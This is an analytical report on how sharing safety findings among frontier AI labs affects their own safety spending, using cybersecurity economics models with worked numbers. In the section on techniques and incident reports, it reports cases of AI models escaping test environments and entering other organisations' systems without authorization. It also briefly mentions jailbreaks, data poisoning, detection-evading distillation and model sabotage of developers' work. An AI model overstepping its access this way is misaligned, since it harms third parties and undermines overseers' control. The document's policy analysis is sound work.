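# Does Sharing Safety Knowledge Raise or Lower Frontier AI Labs' Own Safety Investment?

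## What frontier labs share and what counts as safety investment

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also face many of the same dangers, such as users who talk a model out of its safeguards, outsiders who try to copy it, and models that turn out to be good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon. Several labs have had a formal agreement since March 2025 to tell each other about these dangers. In this report, a pool is any arrangement by which labs give each other safety findings, whether through open publication or confidential exchange.

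Sharing safety knowledge could lower or raise each lab's own safety spending. A lab that receives a rival's finding does not have to pay to discover it, and a lab that shares its own findings gains less of a lead from them, so both have reason to spend less. But sharing could also raise spending, because a lab that hears of a weakness it did not know it had now has something to fix, and researchers often get further when they can build on other people's results. Which effect is larger depends largely on what the labs actually share. It is also easy to confuse how much a lab spends on safety with how much protection it gets.

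### What the labs exchange

The best-documented pool of shared safety information belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023 whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement on sharing safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary, open only to members and narrow in scope. The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, for instance a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) or data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and information about who might be behind them. Capabilities of concern are things a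 model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting on its own for long stretches.

The Forum had first tried the idea on material that labs were publishing anyway. It alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and to OpenAI's reports on hostile users.

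The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the agreement's first year. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions in biology or cybersecurity that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The update gives no count of items and no breakdown by firm, so one member could have supplied nearly everything. It also gives no figures on money or staff. The Forum states that the exchange supported its members' efforts to improve safety. That may well be true, but the Forum runs the exchange, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

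The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) also limits recipients to using what they learn for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. They may use a finding to design evaluations, improve systems that detect misuse, or generate synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap. They may not use it to improve a competing product. Most of the permitted uses require further work from the recipient. A lab that learns of a jailbreak, for example, still has to test it on its own model, write the training examples and run the training.

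Even a lab that cares only about itself might want to pool information about model copying. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to the report, the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and access routes to avoid detection at any single point. A lab that looks only at its own traffic therefore sees only part of the campaign, however much it spends on monitoring. Such information would fit the Forum's category of threats, although the Forum's published accounts of the agreement do not mention distillation by name.

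The examples so far involve sharing knowledge, but two initiatives from September 2026 have more to do with standards and audits. In one, OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which it confirmed in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing requires expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

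The three labs first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the group by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover how labs test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors become certified, but nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the plan, adds that the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, and that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round. It also quotes a skeptic who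 had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

If the authority is created, it will cover standards and, through certification, audits. Labs would share findings with each other mostly as a by-product, though a lab that helps write a testing standard shares some of what it knows about testing.

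On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight each company should have: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is the only part of the accord that resembles pooling safety knowledge. The rest applies to each firm separately. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's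 wording: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The accord creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. But if a signatory does have to build a layer it lacked, its safety spending will rise for a reason unrelated to sharing.

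### Techniques, tests, warnings and incident reports

Different kinds of shared material may affect a lab's safety budget differently, so this section distinguishes four kinds.

A technique is a way of making a model safer, such as a training method or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A lab that receives one saves the cost of inventing it. A test measures how a model behaves. For example, a lab can ask its own model the dual-use questions in the Forum's evaluation datasets and see how often the answers reveal too much. A good score may reassure the lab, and a bad one means the model needs work, but running the test doesn't make the model safer.

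Warnings are reports of a particular danger, such as a jailbreak that worked last week or a hostile group that has begun probing a certain kind of account. The recipient doesn't have to find the problem but still has to fix it. Finally, incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own, as Mascellino recounts. These disclosures were public, so any other lab could read them and check whether its own test environments were properly isolated.

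The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" only for formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. It distinguishes this from information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous and runs in several directions, and it prefers that near misses be shared that way. For the question of what rivals spend on safety, who can read a report matters more than its legal form, because other labs can't learn from a report that stays in a regulator's files.

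Judging by the Forum's three categories, its members mostly share warnings. They have also shared some tests through the joint datasets. The "enhanced safety protocols" might include techniques, though the Forum has not said what those protocols are. The common worry that labs will rely on each other's research instead of doing their own is mainly about techniques, so it may not apply to an exchange of jailbreaks.

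### What labs keep back

Labs also hold back a good deal of safety work, and outsiders do not know how much. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that its researchers needed several colleagues' approval to publish. Anthropic's researchers have described a freer policy, under which teams mostly decide for themselves what to publish, weighing how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it up.

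Some people suspect that labs withhold safety research for commercial reasons. Others think that most unpublished work stays that way because papers take time and many results are small. Both explanations could be true of the same lab, and they cannot be distinguished using public evidence.

Publication lists understate how much labs share, because a lab may still share privately what it doesn't publish. The Forum exists partly so that firms can exchange information that would be dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak. Safety research that also makes models more capable is harder to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a technique for alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) and later helped make chatbots a commercial success. Methods for supervising models on tasks too hard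 for people to check also serve both safety and capability. Labs have reason to be careful with such work even within a closed group of rivals, so they may well share warnings more freely than techniques.

### Spending and protection

A lab's own safety spending, written *x*, is the money, staff time and computing power that it puts into safety itself. Its effective safety level, *z*, is the protection it ends up with, from its own work plus what it uses of others' work. What links the two is the sharing rate, θ: the share of one lab's safety work that benefits another, from 0 (nothing gets across) to 1 (all of it does). With two labs, the simplest way to write the connection is

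z₁ = x₁ + θx₂

and the same for the second lab with the numbers swapped.

Suppose two labs each spend $100 million a year on safety and share nothing, which gives each a safety level of 100. They then pool their work at a sharing rate of one half, so each lab gets half the benefit of the other's spending. Because it now gets some safety work for free, each lab cuts its own spending to $80 million. Its safety level is then 120, with 80 from its own work and 40 from the other lab's. Each lab's safety level has risen by a fifth even though it spends a fifth less.

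Both labs can also end up less protected than before. If each cuts its spending to $60 million, each has the equivalent of $90 million in protection, its own 60 plus half of the other's 60, down from $100 million. The break-even point is $66.7 million, since 66.7 plus half of 66.7 is 100. When both labs cut by the same amount, each can reduce its spending by a fraction θ/(1 + θ), where θ is the sharing rate, before its protection falls below the old level. That fraction is a third at a sharing rate of one half and only about 9 percent at a rate of one tenth.

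Sharing can therefore lower labs' safety investment without making them less safe, so evidence that budgets shrank is not enough to show harm. The formula is crude because it treats each dollar of the rival's work as worth the same fraction of a dollar, whatever the rival spent it on. If both labs had already found the same jailbreak, telling each other about it adds nothing, and the sharing rate for that work is zero however openly they talk.

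In economics, a spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives another firm that did not pay for it. In this example, it is the 40 that each lab gets from the other. Free-riding is spending less because others' spending provides the benefit, as in the cut from 100 to 80. Both labs free-ride here and both end up better protected than before, so the term is not meant as a criticism.

Two firms' choices are strategic substitutes when more by one makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements when more by one makes the other want to do more. Suppose the second lab develops a better filter for biological questions and shares it. If the first lab then cancels its own filter project, the labs' decisions about filter spending are substitutes. Now suppose the second lab also spends more on finding jailbreaks and sends the first lab a long list of prompts that break its model. If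 the first lab responds by hiring people to fix the problem, their decisions about jailbreak spending are complements. The same two labs can be in both situations at once, which is one reason to be wary of a single answer for "safety" as a whole.

Fees to a standards body or an outside auditor count towards *x*, because the lab pays them for safety, even though other people do the work. So if a lab closes its in-house testing team and sends the same money to a joint testing body, *x* does not change. Defences against distillation are more doubtful, because much of what they protect is the lab's revenue. Research that improves both safety and capability is the hardest to classify, and any accounting rule for it will be somewhat arbitrary.

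### What the figures can and cannot show

There is little public data on what frontier labs share or how much they invest in safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The reference case gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The 5 percent is an assumption of the model, and no lab reported it.

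Gan also collects some figures from outside the model. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power. In Gan's scenario computing power doubles every six months, so after two years a lab has sixteen times as much, and 20 percent of the original amount is 1.25 percent of the new total. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

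The closest thing to real accounts is a 2026 figure from one frontier lab, which showed that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That share includes safety research along with everything else the lab does not sell. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company that works this way may not have a fixed safety budget.

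Published safety frameworks are easier to count than safety spending. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. More firms have now put a plan in writing, but a plan can be cheap or expensive to carry out, so the number of frameworks doesn't measure how much firms spend on safety.

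No frontier lab appears to publish a consistently defined yearly figure for its safety staff, its safety budget or the share of its computing power used for safety. Without one, nobody can plot safety investment over time and check whether the trend changed after March 2025.

Counting safety papers would be a poor replacement, because a paper is both a product of safety spending and a way of sharing the results. A fall in the count could mean that a lab does less safety work, does as much but publishes less, or now sends to the Forum what it used to post in public. The sharing agreement could therefore reduce the number of papers even as safety work grew.

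Even a proper series of one lab's safety investment over time would not show what the lab would have invested without the pool. Suppose a lab keeps giving 5 percent of its computing power to safety while its total computing power doubles in six months. Its safety computing also doubles, but if the lab would have raised the share to 7 percent without the pool, sharing lowered its safety investment. Other changes could also affect the figures. Several companies rewrote their safety frameworks in the same year as the agreement, and the White House accord may increase spending on controls and audits from late 2026.

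A control group would help, but all the Frontier Model Forum's members signed at once, so they can be compared only with outsiders, and few of those are at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord and is not among the Forum's six members, but one company with its own peculiarities is a weak basis for a comparison. The Forum intends to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members, which may offer a better opportunity. If those companies join at different dates, a researcher could compare each one's safety spending before and after it joined with the spending of those still waiting, provided the companies start recording the figures before they sign.

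## When a rival's findings replace a lab's own spending

Two labs that each spend $100 million on safety, and then share half the benefit of their work, can each cut spending to $66.7 million without either becoming less protected. Whether they would cut by that much, by more, or not at all depends on how a lab decides what to spend. Cybersecurity research offers a useful account of that decision. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) examined how firms' security budgets change when they join a body such as an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which an industry exchanges information about attacks.

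Researchers found that no firm spends more than before and firms generally spend less. This result depends on an assumption about how a rival's work affects the value of a firm's own work, which probably does not hold for all AI safety research.

### How a firm sets its budget

The model has two firms, and each loses L if someone breaches its security. A firm spends x on its own security and gets y from the other firm, where y is the other firm's spending times the sharing rate θ. The probability of a breach, P(x, y), falls as x or y rises, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

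The firm chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

P(x, y)L + x

The first part is the expected loss from a breach and the second is the security budget. For an AI lab, a breach could be any safety failure that costs it money, such as the theft of a model or a jailbreak that leads to a lawsuit. L covers only the lab's own losses, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that courts, customers or regulators make the lab pay for it.

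A firm that minimises this total keeps spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. If L is $1 billion, another $1 million is worth spending if it lowers the probability of a breach by more than 0.1 percentage points. The amount the firm spends when nobody shares anything is x*.

The effect on a firm's safety budget therefore depends on how a rival's findings change the value of the firm's next dollar of safety spending. Findings that make the firm much safer can also shrink its budget, often because less risk remains for its own spending to remove.

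Gordon and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions. They hold the sharing rate fixed, as if someone could enforce it, although they find that each firm would share nothing if left to choose. They treat L as constant regardless of what happens to the rival. They leave out customers' reactions. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, let customers reward security and found that sharing and security spending can rise together.

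### Interchangeable work

The simplest case is one in which a dollar of the rival's work, once shared, does exactly what a dollar of the firm's own work would do. The probability of a breach then depends only on the sum x + y, which is the effective safety level z. A firm that would stop at x* on its own now stops when the sum reaches x*, whoever paid for it. Its own spending is

x₁ = x* − θx₂

or zero if the rival's contribution already covers x*. If the two firms are alike, both spend the same amount x, so x = x* − θx, and therefore

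x = x*/(1 + θ)

With x* at 100 and θ at one half, each firm spends 66.7 and gets the equivalent of 33.3 from the other, so its safety level is still 100. The firms cut their budgets exactly to the break-even point and take the whole benefit of sharing as savings. Their choices are strategic substitutes, because every extra dollar one firm spends makes the other want to spend 50 cents less.

With n equal firms, each receives findings from n − 1 others, and the formula becomes x*/(1 + (n − 1)θ). Five labs at the same sharing rate spend 33.3 each. Each also receives findings worth 66.7 from the other four, so it is again as safe as it was without sharing, while the five labs' combined spending drops from 500 to 166.7. At a sharing rate of one tenth, the cut is much smaller, and each of the five labs still spends 71.4.

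When labs want different amounts of safety, sharing cuts their spending unevenly. Suppose that, without sharing, one lab would spend 100 and the other 60. At a sharing rate of one half, they spend 93.3 and 13.3, so the first cuts its budget by about 7% and the second by about 78%. If the second lab had wanted to spend 50 or less without sharing, it would have stopped spending altogether. This is one reason to want a breakdown by firm of what the Frontier Model Forum's members contribute, since a modest fall in the group's total could hide a very large cut at one lab.

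Separate deals between labs and a common pool can also have very different effects on safety budgets, even if labs share the same fraction of their work. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study networks in which each member has a target, counts what it gets from its neighbours and makes up the difference. Suppose every lab has a target of 100 and counts half of each partner's spending towards it. If one lab has separate exchange agreements with three rivals, and the rivals have none with each other, the lab in the middle spends nothing and the rivals spend 100 each. The middle lab still reaches a safety level of 150. If all four shared with each other at the same rate, each would spend 40.

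Bramoullé and colleagues cite two studies of other industries where research seems to be interchangeable in this way. Hendricks and Porter found that oil companies drilled fewer exploratory wells when they could learn from each other's results, and Foster and Rosenzweig found signs of free-riding among Indian farmers when new seeds arrived during the Green Revolution. In both settings, one party could learn from another's trial what it would otherwise have paid to find out, such as whether a new seed does well in local soil.

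Some of one AI lab's safety work seems able to replace another's. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models companies that build products on a provider's language model. The provider and each company collect examples for safety training, and Tsoy adds the two amounts together, counting the provider's examples for less because the company's own data suit its tasks better. The companies are the provider's customers, not its rivals, and Tsoy considers only everyday errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice. Still, a large set of examples that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is probably about as close to interchangeable as safety work gets, because a lab that receives one doesn't need to write the same examples again.

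### Less spending with more or less protection

Sharing leaves a firm's safety level exactly the same only if the rival's work is interchangeable with its own. For their general result, Gordon and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a rival's shared work never raises the value of a firm's next dollar of safety spending. Under this assumption, sharing can't increase the firm's spending, but its safety level can rise or fall, and they give an example of each.

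In the example where protection improves, the probability of a breach is

P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1))

and the firm's best choice is to spend √(L/(y + 1)) − 1. To put numbers on it, let L be 100 and let two identical firms share at a rate of 0.75. Without sharing, each spends 9 and has a 10 percent chance of a breach. With sharing, each spends 4, gets 3 from the other and has a 5 percent chance. The budget falls by more than half and so does the expected cost of breaches and security together, from 19 to 9.

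In the example where protection gets worse, the probability is

P = exp(−x² − 2x)/(y + 1)

where exp means the number e raised to the power in brackets. Gordon and colleagues again set L at 100. A firm on its own spends 1.70 and has a breach probability of 0.00185. When its rival contributes y = 1, the firm cuts its spending to 1.56 and the probability rises to 0.00194. The firm has still made a sensible choice by its own lights, because it saves 0.14 and its expected loss grows by only about 0.008.

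A contribution of y = 1 halves the remaining risk in both examples, so the difference must come from how the firm's own spending reduces risk. In the example where protection improves, the first dollars remove the largest percentage of the remaining risk. In the example where it gets worse, each dollar removes a larger percentage than the one before, so a firm that stops early gives up some of its most effective spending. Most of the benefit of a filter for well-known dangerous requests may come from early spending, whereas a team that studies the internal workings of models may need years and a large staff before it finds anything a lab can use. If so, a lab that trims the team because a rival has shared some results could end up less safe than before.

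Gordon and colleagues also give a general test, based on the least a firm could spend, using its rival's findings, and still be as safe as before. If spending another dollar at that point would save more than a dollar, the firm will spend more and end up safer, but if it would save less, the firm will spend less than that amount and end up less safe. Its total expected cost falls in both cases, because it could have kept its old budget and had a lower risk.

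### Why firms still spend too little

Both firms gain from sharing, but they would gain more if each spent somewhat more on safety. A firm stops adding to its spending when the last dollar saves it one dollar. That dollar also saves the rival something, but the firm has no reason to count that saving. If the firms are equal, their work is interchangeable and the sharing rate is one half, the last dollar saves the two firms $1.50 in total.

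How much the labs underspend depends on how quickly risk falls with spending. Suppose the probability of a failure is 1/(1 + z), with z in millions of dollars, and a failure would cost the lab $10.2 billion. A lab on its own would then spend $100 million. If two labs share findings at a rate of one half, each spends $66.7 million, but their combined costs would be lowest if each spent $81.8 million. Each lab therefore underinvests by about $15 million, but correcting this would still leave its spending well below the original $100 million.

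In this example, most of the gain comes from sharing itself. Sharing lowers the sum of each lab's expected losses and safety budget from about $201 million to $168 million. Getting the labs to spend the amount that is best for them jointly would save each only about $3 million more.

The paper's "social welfare", however, counts only the two firms. It leaves out outsiders, who could suffer most of the harm if a frontier model helped someone make a weapon. For them, the right safety level might be far above 100. But outsiders care about the level of protection, not which lab paid for it. If the labs' safety work is interchangeable, sharing leaves outsiders as safe as before, and the labs keep the savings.

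*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, applies similar reasoning to exploratory safety research. Such research is costly to start and its results also benefit others, so companies probably do too little of it.

The underinvestment result has exceptions. Gordon and colleagues describe two unequal firms, one of which spends 6.86, more than the 6.41 it would spend under the best joint plan. (The paper prints 6.99, but its own formula gives 6.86.) The other firm spends 6.29 when it should spend 8.45, so their combined spending is still too low. Each dollar the second firm spends benefits the pair more because it passes on half of its work, while the first passes on only a quarter.

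*Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and Overvest, 2019) finds that organisations can instead spend too much on security when an attacker targets the least protected one and a breach there does little damage to the rest. Each organisation then has an incentive to be better protected than its neighbours, which partly just diverts the attacker to them. Labs that guard their models against theft could be in this position. The finding doesn't apply to accidents, because they aren't directed at the least protected lab.

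To remedy underinvestment, Gordon and colleagues propose that the pool charge each firm for its rival's actual losses and pay that firm a fixed sum, equal to the losses the rival would expect if both firms shared fully and spent the right amounts. Each firm would then want to keep both firms' costs down. But the pool would have to verify the losses and know how spending affects each member's risk. It is hard to see how anyone could work out that effect for a danger no lab has yet experienced.

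### When findings make a lab's own work more valuable

The discussion so far has assumed that a rival's work never raises the value of a firm's next dollar of spending. Gordon and colleagues note in a footnote that if it did, sharing would increase spending, but they call this case unrealistic. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) states the general rule that people put in less effort when others' effort lowers the benefit of adding more of their own, and more when it raises that benefit.

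The footnote's case may be realistic for AI safety. Suppose a lab shares a method for detecting a model's deceptive answers. Another lab might then find more problems in each hour it spends testing its own model, but the method wouldn't help a lab that runs no tests.

A simple function captures this. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, and nobody has fitted it to data:

P = exp(−x(1 + y))

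A contribution of y = 1 makes each dollar of the lab's own spending work twice as hard. If the lab spends nothing, failure is certain whatever its rivals have shared. (This is an extreme form of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, which it builds by doing research itself.) Setting the saving from the next dollar equal to one dollar gives

x = ln(L(1 + y))/(1 + y)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lab spends nothing if L(1 + y) is 1 or less.

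The same findings can lower or raise a lab's spending, depending on L. When L is 100, raising y from 0 to 1 cuts spending from 4.61 to 2.65 and the probability of failure from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. When L is 0.8, the same change in y raises spending from 0 to 0.24 and lowers the probability of failure from 100 percent to 62.5 percent.

The findings make each dollar remove risk faster, which makes the next dollar more valuable. But they also make the dollars already spent more effective, which leaves less risk for the next dollar to remove. If the lab with L = 100 kept its old budget of 4.61, its last dollar would now save only two cents. The lab with L = 0.8 had spent nothing, so only the first effect applies. Its first dollar would have saved 80 cents before the findings, which wasn't worth it, and would now save $1.60.

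In this example, spending rises with y while L(1 + y) is between 1 and about 2.7, then falls. Even the lab with L = 0.8 therefore eventually cuts back, after its spending peaks at 0.29 when y is about 2.4.

Sharing can raise spending on serious dangers as well as on trivial ones, such as a danger with an L of 0.8. A lab may spend nothing on a serious danger because nobody knows how to work on it effectively. Suppose L is 100 but each dollar is only 0.8 percent as effective as before, so that P = exp(−0.008x(1 + y)). The lab's first dollar again saves only 80 cents, so the lab spends nothing. When y rises to 1, it spends 29.4.

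Sharing findings tends to raise spending on work that was hardly worth starting, and to lower it on work labs were already doing a lot of. At frontier labs, it probably lowers spending on defence against familiar jailbreaks. It may raise spending on research into whether a model would secretly sabotage its developer's work, at least at labs that have put little into it, though both examples are guesses.

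However, the early findings must come from outside or from a lab with more at stake. Two identical labs with L = 0.8 both spend nothing, so neither has anything to share and both stay at zero. If a lab with L = 100 and a lab with L = 0.8 share findings at a rate of about 0.23 in each direction, the first cuts its spending from 4.61 to 4.42 and the second raises its own from 0 to 0.24, so their combined spending rises slightly.

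Productive findings also don't prevent cuts to a budget that is already large. Two identical labs with L = 100 and a sharing rate of one half would each spend 2.44, a cut of 47 percent, compared with a third when the work is interchangeable. Their probability of failure would still fall by more than half, to 0.45 percent.

### Warnings and the decision to wait

A warning can also change a lab's budget by showing how serious a problem is. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), which the three researchers behind the 2003 paper wrote with Lei Zhou, takes up this possibility. It starts from the observation that firms often put off security spending until after a major breach. Waiting can be rational because the firm may learn whether it needs to spend the money at all.

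In their example, an invented company has already committed $1.5 million to security and could spend another $1 million on consultants. The consultants would save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and it will know which after one month. If it hires them at once, its expected gain over the year is $440,000 after paying the fee. If it waits a month and hires them only if the savings turn out to be high, its expected gain is $600,000, so it waits.

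Now the company joins a pool, and other firms' experience lets it predict the savings with 85 percent accuracy. If the prediction is high, it does best to hire the consultants immediately; otherwise, it waits to see what the savings are. The chance that it hires them at some point in the year rises from 50 to 57.5 percent, and its expected security spending rises from $2 million to $2.075 million.

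The extra $75,000 comes entirely from false alarms, in which the company hires consultants it turns out not to need. Perfect information would eliminate these and return expected spending to $2 million, though the company would spend the money sooner. If the prediction were less than about 72 percent accurate, the company would ignore it and wait as before. Spending therefore rises only when the prediction is accurate enough to act on but still imperfect. The earlier timing may be the more useful result for AI labs, since a lab that waits for its own incident may find out about a problem too late.

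Cai and Zhao (2023), in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment*, object that the example treats the threat as random, when an attacker decides whether to attack. They add an attacker to the model and find that sharing lowers the rate at which the firm invests. The firm needs to defend against attacks often enough that attacking isn't worthwhile, and better information lets it do that while spending less when nobody is attacking.

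Their objection carries weight for jailbreaks and attempts to steal models, where labs face people who adapt, but much less for a fault in a lab's own test environment. If one lab reports that its model reached the internet from a supposedly closed test, another lab with the same fault will still have to pay to fix it.

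## How competition for customers and joint budgets change the answer

Gordon and colleagues' model of security budgets does not include customers, but real labs sell competing products. If a lab shares a finding that makes a rival's AI model cheaper to run safely, the rival can cut prices and take customers. This gives the lab another reason to spend less on safety work it will have to share. But customers may pay more for an AI model they trust, which could raise safety spending. Labs could also set their safety budgets jointly, and whether that raises or lowers spending depends on how much safety knowledge they share.

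### Safety work that lowers a lab's costs

The standard model of research spillovers between competitors comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of every unit a firm sells, and part of the benefit reaches its rival. The model is about ordinary industrial research, but it also fits safety work if failures cost a lab money in proportion to its sales. For example, every million queries might bring a certain number of refunds, legal claims and staff hours spent handling abuse, and safety work would reduce all three.

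Before any research, a unit costs A. If the labs do x₁ and x₂ of safety work, the first lab's unit cost is

A − x₁ − θx₂

so the effective safety level, z₁, is the amount by which its unit cost has fallen. Here x measures safety work by its effect on cost. The work costs γx²/2 in money, so twice as much work costs four times as much. The price of the product is a − bQ, where Q is the two labs' total output, and M = a − A is the market margin, the gap between the most any customer would pay and the unit cost before research.

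After the labs have done their research, each picks the output that earns it most, given the other's output. The first lab then sells

q₁ = (M + (2 − θ)x₁ + (2θ − 1)x₂)/3b

If the first lab does one more unit of safety work, its own cost falls by 1, which raises its sales by 2/(3b). Its rival's cost falls by θ, which lowers the first lab's sales by θ/(3b). The net effect on the first lab's sales is therefore (2 − θ)/(3b). The rival's sales fall by 1/(3b) because the first lab's cost has fallen, and rise by 2θ/(3b) because the rival's own cost has fallen, so the net effect on the rival's sales is (2θ − 1)/(3b).

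Each lab's profit is bq² minus the cost of its research. If each lab sets its own budget to maximise its own profit, both do

x = M(2 − θ)/(K − (2 − θ)(1 + θ))

where K = 4.5bγ, which is large when research is expensive. With M = 10 and K = 9, each lab does 2.86 of safety work without sharing, 2.22 at a sharing rate of one half and 1.43 when the labs share everything. The fall in money is steeper. If b is 1 and γ is 2, the three budgets are 8.2, 4.9 and 2.0, so full sharing halves the work and cuts spending by three quarters.

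The effective safety level, by contrast, rises from 2.86 without sharing to 3.33 at a sharing rate of one half, then falls back to 2.86 with full sharing. It peaks at one half whatever M and K are, because the sharing rate affects it only through (2 − θ)(1 + θ), which is 2 at both ends and 2.25 in the middle. Partial sharing therefore leaves both labs safer than no sharing. With full sharing, they use the whole benefit to reduce their own safety spending, as they do when their work is interchangeable and they don't compete.

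In this model, more sharing always lowers the budgets that labs set separately. Spending falls as θ rises whenever (2 − θ)² is less than K, and that condition must hold for the labs to have a best budget.

At high sharing rates, the labs' budgets are strategic complements, meaning that each lab spends more when its rival does. With these numbers and no sharing, a lab's best reply to its rival is 4 − 0.4x₂, so it spends less when the rival spends more. With full sharing, its best reply is (10 + x₂)/8, so it spends slightly more. Yet both labs spend least under full sharing. Complementarity describes how a lab reacts to a change in its rival's budget at a given sharing rate, so it doesn't imply that a higher sharing rate would raise either lab's spending.

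### When labs set their budgets together

Under joint budgeting, firms set their research spending together to maximise joint profit, while still competing for customers. Each lab's work now counts for its effect on both labs' sales. Adding 2 − θ and 2θ − 1 gives 1 + θ, and the amount of work becomes

x = M(1 + θ)/(K − (1 + θ)²)

With the same M and K, the results are:

| Sharing rate θ | Work per lab, separate budgets | Safety level, separate budgets | Work per lab, joint budgets | Safety level, joint budgets |
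|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

The two arrangements give the same result at θ = 0.5 because 2θ − 1 is then zero. At that value, a lab's safety work neither helps nor hurts its rival's sales, so coordinating gives the labs no reason to change how much of it they do.

When sharing is below one half, one lab's safety work takes customers from the other, and both earn more if they agree to do less of it. Without sharing, joint budgeting cuts safety work by more than half and raises each lab's profit from 10.2 to 12.5 (with b = 1 and γ = 2). In effect, the labs stop competing for customers on safety. When sharing is above one half, each lab's safety work helps the other on balance, so labs that budget separately do too little of it and joint budgeting raises spending.

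But this compares joint budgets with separate budgets at the same sharing rate. A sharing rate of one half isn't enough for joint budgets to raise spending above its level before labs shared anything. In this example, the rate has to reach about 0.72 before each lab spends more than its original 2.86. Protection returns to its pre-sharing level at a lower rate, about 0.41, which is the same for any M and K.

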